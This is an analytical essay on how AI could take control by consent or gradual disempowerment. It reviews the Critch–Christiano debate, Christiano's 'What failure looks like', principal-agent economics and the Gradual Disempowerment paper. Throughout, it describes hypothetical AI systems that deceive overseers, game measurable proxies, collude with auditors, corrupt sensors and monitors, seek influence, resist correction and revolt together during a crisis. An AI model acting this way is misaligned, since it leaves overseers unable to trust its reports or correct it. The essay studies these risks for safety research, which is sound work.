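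Critch asked Shulman whether he was claiming that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each reduce their control over their technology, and the safety of what it does, until they unintentionally caused human extinction. He estimated at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world. Both estimates were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pushing to regulate the industry.

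These numbers are compatible with Shulman's view, because Critch's 10% includes futures in which AI systems lie to their governments. Shulman replied that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it very hard to make the story of the corporate boards work without an extreme failure to align individual systems. He thought reasonably effective alignment methods would remove most of the risk.

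A different participant suggested that AI advisers could be honest but bad at their job. In the participant's example, two governments let AI systems run military decisions, and each system recommends instant retaliation because it believes this will prevent war. The systems tell the leaders exactly what they are doing, and war breaks out anyway. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems so poor at forecasting. The participant answered that leaders who have seen a system outperform people in many fields may assume it does so in this one too. If so, an honest adviser protects a government only if someone has also tested its judgement.

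Christiano seems less confident than Shulman that a warning would be enough. In a later post, he wrote that even a consensus about the danger might lead to a totally unproductive response. He called it wishful thinking to read a story of disaster and conclude that people wouldn't let it happen.

### Removing each failure in turn

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, discussed Critch's post together with a story that Christiano published a week later, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and found the two very similar. Critch presented his story mainly as a coordination failure, while Christiano labelled his an alignment failure. Shah thought each story needed both failures and would be implausible if either were removed or made much less severe. Critch agreed.

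To test this on the Production Web, suppose first that every company's AI does what its shareholders want whether or not anyone is checking. The boards still cancel their meetings because their rivals do, but they lose very little by it. The companies automate and grow, and the owners can draw on the wealth whenever they like. The story's ending can't happen, because it depends on companies ceasing to supply people they no longer need.

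Even if AI systems were loyal to their owners, people who own no shares would have no claim on any company and might depend on taxes or charity to live. Loyal AI systems could also ruin the air and water together, since each company's owners would suffer only a small part of the harm from its pollution. Christiano granted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher in the discussion, replied that people could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. The owners would still hear about the pollution from their own AI systems, and this would be a failure of human politics, with no misaligned AI in charge.

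If the AI systems were just as misaligned but every board kept holding its meetings and every government enforced the rule, the boards might notice the drift and prevent a takeover. One participant called this safety through constant vigilance, and thought it might work for systems that honestly pursue a flawed measure of success.

It would not work for systems that have learned to make their results look good, as happens in Christiano's story. In one example, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report with no real revenue behind it. People notice such failures, repair them and improve their oversight. But it is easier for AI systems to control what people see than to make things go well, and they eventually seize the sensors and kill or disempower everyone. Christiano said that in this story society handles AI more competently than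 he expects and alignment is somewhat harder.

Shah's claim therefore holds well for the Production Web as Critch explained it, in which the AI is only slightly misaligned and a meeting is enough to correct it. It holds less well when misalignment is severe, because an agreement to keep checking is useless if the checks fail. People would then have to agree not to use such systems until somebody knows how to align them, which is a much stronger agreement. Christiano's story also stops being a takeover by consent once the systems start controlling what people see.

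### Later versions of Critch's side

By 2023, Critch had built the idea into a general classification of large-scale harms from AI, written with Russell. It sorts harms by who is responsible for them and places the Production Web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is accountable for the technology. Critch and Russell call the ordinary alignment problem, in which one AI system should serve one person, single/single delegation. In multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many AI systems, and the systems can undo one another's work even when each pursues its own users' aims. Critch and Russell argue that research has focused too much on a single misaligned system. They apply the same criticism to Russell's earlier model, which treated humanity as one person and its technology as one machine.

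They don't dismiss alignment, though. Their list of ways a single system can fail its user includes deception and "racketeering", in which the system creates problems that make the user depend on it more. They argue that the companies in the Production Web become harmful because neither production nor consumption gives them any incentive to protect people. Christiano's objection still applies, because a company aligned with its owners would protect them without a further incentive.

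Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends the deaths. One of their five categories covers deaths that no one intends. In its example story, people befriend humanoid robots and some countries grant them legal rights. Human politicians all but promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves by the usual measures. Later some AI systems hold office themselves, and robots come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable than farming, and most people starve.

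People in this story hand over political authority openly and mostly out of admiration, and competition plays a smaller part than in the Production Web. But Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why robots that were such good friends would let people starve, a question much like Christiano's about the shareholders. They also deliberately propose no solutions, because any means of preventing such deaths gives somebody the power to prevent them, and they considered who should have that power beyond the scope of the paper.

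### What each diagnosis recommends

A funder who agrees with Christiano would do best to fund research that makes aligned systems cheaper and more capable. If the alignment tax is small, a board gains little by choosing a less aligned system, so competition does less damage. Shulman thought such research was more useful than technical work on interactions among many AI systems, because aligned systems could do that work themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the earlier coordination problems, between the people developing AI, were more important.

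Critch accepted that alignment research is valuable, but argued that technology companies already have strong reasons to pay for it. He thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries with powerful AI could bargain with and govern one another. This work includes research on fairness, transparency and group decisions, as well as talking to governments. He said he would change his mind if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. Christiano replied that in Critch's own story the companies are trying to do this and failing, which is a reason to help them. He was sceptical of most of the technical work Critch favoured, and preferred research on how existing people and institutions coordinate.

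Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether alignment research might bring dangerous systems into use sooner. In an earlier comment, Critch wrote that reliability largely decides when companies deploy a technology. Christiano thought this contradicted the Production Web, in which companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable. Critch answered that companies wait only until a system is reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which takes less reliability than keeping people safe.

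Shah guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but he thought it mattered much more which of the two subjects interested them. Critch emphatically agreed that interest mattered more. It would help a funder to know how much effort checking will take as AI systems improve. If checks stay easy and reliable and companies skip them anyway, rules that bind all competitors deserve more of the money. If checks become harder or stop working, such rules would mostly provide more time for alignment research, which would have to produce better ways to check.

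## "What failure looks like": institutions steered by what can be measured

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), written two years before his argument with Critch, describes how people could keep checking their AI systems while the checks slowly lost their value. In Part I, institutions come to depend on AI systems that pursue measurable goals, and people gradually lose control. In Part II, some AI systems try to expand their own influence, and people can lose control suddenly. Christiano called these the most important problems if nobody finds a way to build AI systems that try to do what people intend.

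### Measurable goals

A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice's victory would lead to the kind of society he wants takes more than trial and error. Somebody has to understand the question, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies, so it helps much more with persuading Bob than with advising him.

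Christiano expects people to choose proxies for what they care about, and the proxies to work at first. In his scenario, companies that serve customers well make profits, but eventually the most profitable strategies are manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. When investors in these companies try to use their gains to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Legislation that aims to look effective ends up making it harder for voters to see the problems it should solve.

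His remaining example is law enforcement, which he sketches in only two sentences, so the details here are invented. A city has 10,000 crimes a year, and residents report half of them. The police adopt software that plans patrols, and they judge it by the number of reported crimes. At first it sends officers to the right streets, and both crime and reports fall. When the easy improvements run out, the police let the software experiment with other procedures, including the form for reporting a crime, and keep any change that lowers the number of reports.

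| Strategy | Crimes | Share that residents report | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Better patrols | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| A longer reporting form | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |

The city adopts the longer form, although it prevents no crime. When a criminologist notices, the city restores the old form and adds a survey that asks residents how safe they feel. That works until the software finds that reassuring messages raise the survey score more easily than safer streets do. The city adds another measure, and the cycle repeats.

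Christiano thinks people can keep up for a while by recognising such problems, improving the proxies and banning abuses. Later the systems become too complex for human reasoning to repair, so people give the repairs to AI and judge those by a measurable goal too. By then, nearly any reform would lower some system's score, and the systems' combined efforts work against it. At the end of his example, the police hide their failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens, while the figures show a safe city.

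People may never agree that something has gone wrong. They do get richer for a while, and they can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some states may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

### Misleading people without a plan

Trial and error can produce misleading output that nobody planned, as it did when hurried readers rated AI summaries. So Part I does not necessarily contradict the claim that a takeover needs no deception, even though Christiano writes there that human reasoning will lose to "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception" that improves by trial and error. If the police tested a thousand versions of a weekly safety bulletin and kept those after which residents felt safer, versions that left out unsolved burglaries would do well, and after a year the bulletin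 would never mention them.

A more capable system could produce the same bulletin through strategic deception, leaving out the burglaries because it predicts that residents would feel less safe if they knew about them. If a newspaper began to publish every burglary, the less capable system would probably keep its old format until its scores fell, whereas the more capable one could see at once that silence no longer worked and look for another way to reassure people. A city could arrange such a change to find out which system it had, provided that the system didn't recognise the test.

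Christiano doesn't limit Part I to the first type of system. In a later discussion of the essay, he explained that the AI systems in both parts understand the world in detail, while people work by trial and error, choosing among systems they don't understand. The longer the city selects for reassured residents, the more likely it seems to end up with a system that deliberately misleads them. People in Part I could therefore hand over most of their authority before any system plans to deceive them, and deception could later help keep them from taking it back. The essay makes a stronger case that people could hand over authority without being lied to than that they would continue to consent.

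### Whether people could change course

Part I doesn't involve human extinction, so how bad it is depends largely on whether people could still change course. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons why they might not. A police chief who gives up software that lowers reported crime may lose the job, even if the chief knows the software is biased. People who profit from such systems will lobby to keep them, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. Others may honestly doubt that anything is wrong, because every clear measure is improving. Society may become unable to function without the systems, and the systems may resist correction. Rohin Shah thought these last two reasons mattered most.

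Clarke compared this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British did make the Māori better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Shah found the comparison surprisingly close. It shows how sensible decisions by separate leaders can add up to a loss of control that none of them wanted. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because the British were people with their own aims from the beginning.

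Shah was less convinced by the policing example. He thought a city choosing between less crime with a biased algorithm and more crime with biased officers might still choose the algorithm after careful thought. He also questioned Clarke's worry that AI would make tampering with measurements harder to detect. Officers had manipulated figures under CompStat, New York's system for managing its police by crime statistics, and people eventually found out. Shah thought a single AI system was easier to inspect than a human mind, so replacing individual officers needn't make detection harder. He accepted that replacing a whole department with one system probably would make it harder.

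### Systems that seek influence

Part II begins with AI training, in which developers search through a great many policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keep those that score well. A policy aimed at gaining influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to do so, which makes this outcome more likely. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might instil roughly the right goal before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

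Developers would struggle to weed out influence-seeking systems, because any test for trustworthy behaviour gives those systems a reason to look trustworthy. At first they would provide useful services and sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company runs off with its money. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would have persuaded them to act.

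Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. At that point, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from securing power after such a failure than from cooperating. Christiano expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few breakdowns could set off others. Afterward, people would still face powerful systems they couldn't get rid of. He also described a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

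Part II fits takeover by consent less well than Part I does. A system that behaves harmlessly in order to gain influence is hiding its goal, so people who trust it are victims of concealed delegation. One reviewer of the essay called Part II a treacherous turn spread piecemeal across society. But Christiano expected people to understand the general danger, though not how large it was. Since reducing it would also be expensive, they might do little until they had a clear warning. A government that allows thousands of such police systems is therefore accepting a risk it has heard about, even if each chief who installs one has a false belief about it.

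### Watching carefully and still losing control

People are much more careful in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Once they can no longer follow what the robots in a factory are doing, they judge AI systems by results, such as dividends, popular products and cities that survive simulated wars. These results are sometimes false. One AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the reports coming out of it. Engineers respond by penalising any success that later proves false, and by adding satellites, a hundred extra cameras and a second layer of auditors to check the first.

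At first, automated watchdogs warn people about real dangers, and people act on the warnings. Later, the watchdogs trained to find frightening possibilities always find some, while other automated auditors report that all is well. People can't tell which to believe and become numb to the warnings. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machines whose purpose they can't work out.

For much of the story, people could still shut everything down. They know they don't understand what they have built, and many are frightened. But according to their AI systems' forecasts, a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and people have beautiful new homes and better health. This is only partly open delegation, because people knowingly rely on systems they can't understand but have no clear evidence that the systems' goals are bad, whereas the directors in Critch's example do get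 a warning.

Christiano thought this exact story was unlikely, and placed its assumptions about alignment and about society's competence each at about the 10th to 20th percentile of what he expected. He thought a real society might collapse into fraud and quarrelling much earlier. He imagined the change taking about three years. A much slower one would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

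Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, described a similar world in which very few people understand the most important domains. AI systems write most code, make most trades, design and run factories, and would fight any war. He didn't consider this bad in itself, since he couldn't explain how an Amazon warehouse works either and trusts that somebody has made sensible decisions about it. But in the world he described, AI systems would make most of those decisions, and often no person would understand them. People who can't judge a decision beforehand have to try it and judge the outcome, so they train AI systems on outcomes and use other AI systems as monitors.

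Correcting a system then has uncertain results. Suppose it disables a server to hide an error, and its developers mark this as bad behaviour. The system might learn to stop doing such things, or it might learn to prevent anyone from marking them as bad. Christiano did not know which it would learn. One badly behaved system would matter little, because others would expose or oppose it. He worried more about many systems with the same flaw. Each would gain from a revolt only if the others joined in, as in a human coup, and a war could give them all the opportunity at once.

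He put the chance of such outcomes in the "tens of percent", short of very likely, and expected laboratory experiments to provide clear evidence in advance if the problem was real. But he doubted that mild evidence would be enough to change people's behavior. He predicted that people would go on using language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

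In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic asked why Part I was likely enough to worry about. The critic's main example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled on a common-sense diet. The critic argued that people apply new methods too widely at first, then notice where they fail and stop using them there.

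Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything, and he knew what a reasonable meal looked like. An AI system that acts without approval can do harm before anyone sees its plan, and a false crime figure is harder to spot than a menu that includes a tank of vinegar. Dantzig's example is a good reason to expect people to catch crude failures, but Christiano expects that too.

The critic also saw no particular evidence of Part I by the end of the 2010s, although companies already used a lot of machine learning. Some has since appeared on a small scale, such as the AI summaries with invented quotations. The critic's remaining objection was that Christiano gave no reason to single out measurement among the limits of machine learning, which also include its need for large datasets. One reason is that people rely on measurements to discover failures, so a system with a bad proxy can appear to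 perform excellently, while a shortage of data will often lead to visibly poor results.

### Agency rents

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's fears didn't fit what economists know about delegation. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. If the principal can't fully observe what the agent knows or does, the agent may earn an agency rent, which is pay beyond what the work would require if the principal could see everything.

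Suppose a shop owner hires a manager to run a new venture. The venture has an 80% chance of success if the manager works carefully and a 40% chance if the manager is idle. The manager needs at least 10 to make up for the effort of careful work, so an owner who could watch the manager would pay 10. If the owner sees only whether the venture succeeds, and can't fine the manager when it fails, the owner has to offer a bonus for success. A bonus of 25 is just enough, because the manager then expects to gain 10 either way: 0.8 × 25 − 10 from careful work, or 0.4 × 25 from being idle. The owner pays 20 on average for 10 worth of effort, so the rent is 10. A rival manager can't win the job by accepting a bonus of 20, because the owner can work out that the rival would then do better by being idle.

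Hanson thought that such rents grow roughly in line with the activity. If everything in the example were ten times larger, the manager's rent would be 100, and the owner would also gain ten times as much. He took Christiano to be predicting that smarter agents would leave their principals worse off overall, and knew of no research that supported this. He pointed out that economists' models already assume perfectly rational agents, and that the rents are usually modest. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer advisers. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III, but adult rulers have also lost thrones to their advisers, so the comparison depends on whether child rulers lost theirs more often than adults did.

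Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that existing models provide little evidence either way. The perfectly rational agents in these models usually choose among actions the principal already knows about. The shop owner can set the right bonus only because they know the manager will be either careful or idle. Suppose the manager can also fake the venture's success, at an effort of 1, and the owner hasn't thought of this. With the bonus at 25, faking earns the manager 24 and careful work earns 10, so the manager fakes it and the owner pays for a success that never happened.

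The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such a conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions, which may be why economists give it little attention. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson raised the problem of unforeseen actions mainly against Bostrom's scenario, but it seems to apply to Part I as well, where a proxy fails because a system finds an unforeseen way to improve the figure.

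Researchers have since applied the same ideas to current AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines the economics and law of agency. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward that a developer specifies to an incomplete contract, because no developer can write down everything that matters. This problem is close to Part I and requires no deception. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is closer to Part II, since its case study is AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

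Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. People could become richer in absolute terms, as he thinks Americans have while China has risen, and still lose their share of influence over the future to AI systems that accumulate rents. In his view, they would become poorer only if a conflict broke out. Economists' models can estimate the rents but not what the agents later do with them. Carlier and Davidson still thought Hanson's reading was reasonable given the essay's wording. They also reported researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution while life has kept improving. But people could still correct the proxies throughout that period.

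Most of the models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argued that institutions might be too weak to do this with advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson answered that people who couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems would soon notice and stop using the systems. A commenter countered that people might carry on anyway if the losses were small compared with the benefits. Carlier and Davidson suspected that under strong competition, perhaps in wartime, principals would delegate despite a known risk of catastrophe and leave humanity worse off.

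## Gradual Disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

In the scenarios so far, at least some AI systems pursue the wrong thing, even if only slightly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if none did. In its scenario, companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI wherever it does a job better or more cheaply. The economy, culture and the state then no longer need people, and so stop serving them. No AI system betrays anyone, and no group of systems works together to gain power.

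Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on human work and thought. A ruler who cares nothing for his subjects still has to keep most of them fed and somewhat loyal, because they grow the crops, pay the taxes and fill the army. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever existed without it.

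*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that states have seized property and organised genocide. But it argues that those states still needed people, who therefore kept some influence, and that states that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. So most production serves people who can pay for it, and they can pay mainly because others need their work.

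Earlier machines did not end institutions' need for people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do, and workers who lost one task could move to a harder one. If AI can also choose the sum, there may be no harder task left for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to make the change quickly, because they can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, and labour law and payroll taxes apply to workers but not to software. People may also react before the software is ready. For example, medical students who expect AI to read X-rays in ten years might not train as radiologists, and hospitals would then need the AI because they couldn't find enough radiologists.

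Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people own shares or receive payments from the state and may live better than before, but a shrinking part of the economy responds to what they want. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing would become unaffordable, while entertainment and perhaps drugs would be cheap because AI lowers the cost of intellectual work.

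"Gradual Disempowerment" also includes a simplified model, adapted from economists' work, in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before machines can do everything. If this is right, people would have the least reason to stop automating when stopping would be easiest.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. A good recipe spreads because it helps the people who know it. A harmful belief can also spread, by exploiting fears or forcing people to take part, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could remove this limit, because an idea could keep spreading among machines after harming its human believers.

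Gradual Disempowerment gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour, so the case also suggests that people can correct such a pattern once they notice it.

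People would have good reasons to let AI into their culture. AI companions can offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from anyone they know. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, those who refuse it would miss more, much as people who refuse to hire a lawyer now do badly in court. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

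### The state

A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, money and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such states with rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue. A rentier government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

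Police officers and soldiers also restrain governments, since they can refuse an order and have relatives among the people they might have to shoot. Automated forces would remove this restraint, and surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens would need an AI system to understand them.

Most of this could look like good government. AI officials don't take bribes or build factions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime might fall and public services improve. Citizens would still vote and ministers would still sign the laws, but their control would be only nominal if nobody understood the drafts well enough to change them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that citizens without work can influence the state only by campaigning for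 a larger share of what AI produces. He said a democracy with millions of full-time campaigners might fall behind governments that restrict civil liberties.

### How one loss speeds the next

A hypothetical country raises 100 billion a year, 70 billion from taxes on workers' wages and purchases and 30 billion from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over half of all paid work. Revenue from workers falls to 35 billion, but AI firms do so well that revenue from profits rises to 115 billion.

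| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from workers | 70 billion | 35 billion |
| Revenue from company profits | 30 billion | 115 billion |
| Total revenue | 100 billion | 150 billion |
| Revenue lost if workers' earnings and spending fall by a tenth | 7% | 2.3% |
| Revenue lost if company profits fall by a tenth | 3% | 7.7% |

The treasury is richer than ever, but its revenue now depends more on AI firms than on workers' wages. Neglecting schools used to reduce tax revenue, because badly educated workers earn less, but now it costs the state very little. Annoying AI firms has become the biggest risk to the budget. A finance minister who has to choose between new schools and cheap electricity for data centres will feel this pressure however much she cares about children.

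Next, the government taxes the AI firms to pay an income to everyone who has lost a job. This replaces the lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, so they have less power over it just when they need more. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the state now has to do what the job market used to do.

Meanwhile, the firms spend part of their profits on lobbying and on buying media companies, as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Voters hear mainly that higher taxes would drive the firms abroad and end the payments, so they elect a government that cuts the tax. The payments then fall behind the price of land and energy. Citizens have less money to support a newspaper or a party that would argue for raising the payments again, and none of this requires an AI system to disobey its owner or lie.

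Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another can fail in a similar way. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state leaves it more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate how strong any of these links is, and its comparison with oil is less alarming than it sounds. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Oil income gives a government less reason to listen to its citizens, but elections and courts that already work can hold out for a long time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed with the paper in his review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but doubted that taxes were the crucial link. He thought ordinary people matter to rulers because they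 can rebel or not be there to do the work. Both threats would weaken as machines took over jobs and policing, so his argument doesn't depend on taxes.

### When this is a takeover by misaligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole institutions as well as to AI systems. In their sense, an economy is misaligned if it no longer gives people what they want, and this can happen while every AI system in it follows its instructions. It can therefore happen without a takeover by misaligned AI, which, as defined at the start, requires that AI systems with goals bad by human standards make the most consequential decisions.

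Suppose that an AI system manages a pension fund's land and has instructions to earn the highest return. It sells the farmland to a company that builds data centres, thousands of similar funds do the same, and food becomes expensive. Whether misaligned AI has taken over depends on what the trustees knew and wanted:

- The trustees review the sales, could stop them, and prefer the money. People have made this decision, and if it harms others, the fault is theirs.
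- The trustees wanted a good return for members who also have to eat, but they stopped reviewing sales years ago. The system has followed its instructions to the letter and still acts against the wishes of the people it works for, because the instructions were a proxy. If systems like it decide how most land is used and nobody can take the decision back, this is a takeover through unexamined delegation.
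- The trustees review every sale and dislike it, and the AI system tells them honestly what will happen. They sell anyway, because funds that keep farmland earn less and lose their members to other funds. The harm comes from competition among people, and a law that bound all the funds could stop it.

Only the unreviewed sales fit the claim that misaligned AI can gain control by consent. The third case is the pure coordination failure that Critch and Christiano argued about. The distinction matters less to Kulveit and colleagues, because most people lose influence in all of these cases.

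Mowshowitz says the scenario does not require misalignment, disobedience, revolt or collusion, but he thinks the paper should have stated a further assumption, that AI systems will increasingly act without any owner in practical control because owners who insist on approving decisions lose to those who don't. He argues that anyone who wants a result does best by giving an AI system that goal and letting it act freely. This brings the scenario closer to a takeover. A system that nobody can redirect, with a goal as narrow as making the most money, may still be faithful to its original instructions, but it becomes misaligned in effect as soon as its owner would want something else.

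### Measuring the loss and resisting it

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track how much influence people still have. In the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Cultural measures would include the share of widely read or watched material produced by AI and how many people have close relationships with AI. Developers could also test whether their models can move people emotionally or invent new ideologies, instead of mostly testing mathematics and programming. In politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it, and whether elections and consultations still change outcomes.

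Some of these would be hard to interpret. If a director signs every plan that an AI system drafts, the company's records will show a human decision. Counting how often directors change the drafts would help, but a low number could mean either that they have stopped reading or that the drafts are good. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss becomes critical, and list both as open research questions. Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection, asking what anyone would do after finding a problem.

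The paper proposes two kinds of measures. The first would limit AI's influence through mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, a progressive tax on AI revenue, and social norms against unaccountable AI. The second would strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better forecasting. Kulveit and colleagues expect the limits to work mostly as stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading them as they become more costly, and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

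Mowshowitz thinks each limit is weaker than it looks. An AI system that may not own property can pay someone to hold it on its behalf. A human overseer will probably approve a decision they can't follow if they know that arguing with the system will slow the company down. Mowshowitz supports a tax on AI income and notes that current taxes on human wages have the opposite effect. But he doesn't see how a tax office would separate the two kinds of income when most people act on AI advice.

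*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critic's rough notes on the paper's argument, objects to the aim of such limits. The critic says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake. On this view, a country would be right to let good AI advisers write its laws, as a family is right not to let a ten-year-old manage its savings. The comparison works only if somebody can tell that the advisers are good, and the critic does require strong evidence of alignment.

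### Whether owners and voters keep control

The most direct objection is that people will still own everything. If machines do all the work, the critic argues, then all income comes from capital, and capital belongs to people. AI could invest that money for them. Even if AI systems were paid wages, competition among copies could drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which films and books succeed. Anyone whom AI had harmed or manipulated would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

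The critic accepts that this argument protects only some people. Most citizens own little and could lose their influence while the owners of AI companies and the heads of powerful states keep theirs. The critic considers this a serious risk, and an unusual one because nobody would have to plan it, but calls it a concentration of power among people. After a couple of days with the paper, the critic guesses that everyone losing power despite a solution to the technical alignment problem is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

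The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection. He thought competing AI systems were much more likely to form lasting checks and balances than to unite against humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the paper doesn't assume AI systems will unite, and that checks and balances among people have never guaranteed anything to monkeys. He also expected many AI systems to end up without owners because people would choose to release them.

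I think the critic has the stronger argument here. An investor can let an AI system trade all year without consulting her and still collect the profits in December, so competition gives her a reason to stop supervising the system but no reason to give it the money. Whether she gets the profits depends on whether the system pays out when she asks and whether a court would make it. If it does pay, she has kept effective control of her wealth, even if she understands little of the trading. If it doesn't, the system was misaligned in the ordinary sense.

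Ownership can still be a weak form of control. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) helps to explain why, although it does not discuss *Gradual Disempowerment*. It defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and carry out your plans even when others act against you, and argues that efficient arrangements often reduce it. For instance, free trade made Americans richer but left even military supply chains dependent on Chinese factories. Similarly, under a tax on land value, a group that uses its building as a community centre would owe as much as a business on the same site, so it would have to earn money to pay the tax. People who live on dividends from automated companies would likewise be rich in normal times but helpless if the companies stopped paying.

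The same essay supports the owners on one point, since its writer regards strong property rights as one of citizens' best defences against the state. The writer also admits that people who think in economic terms have made some very good forecasts about AI, including how widely it would spread and how much investors would put into it.

The critic suggests that a government could help people who own little by taxing AI firms and giving every citizen a sum that they must invest, letting them spend only the interest. Citizens would then have an income of their own, instead of depending, as in the chain above, on a payment that each new government could cut in its annual budget. A later government could repeal the law, but taking away property that people already have is usually harder than letting a payment fall behind prices.

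One of the paper's authors thinks that such replies often shift the problem from one institution to another. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), he describes conversations in which people answered the economic worry by saying that the state would redistribute, the political worry by pointing to democratic culture, and the cultural worry by proposing an economic or political solution. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but all three institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time. This is an account of his own conversations, and it can't show how much each institution would weaken.

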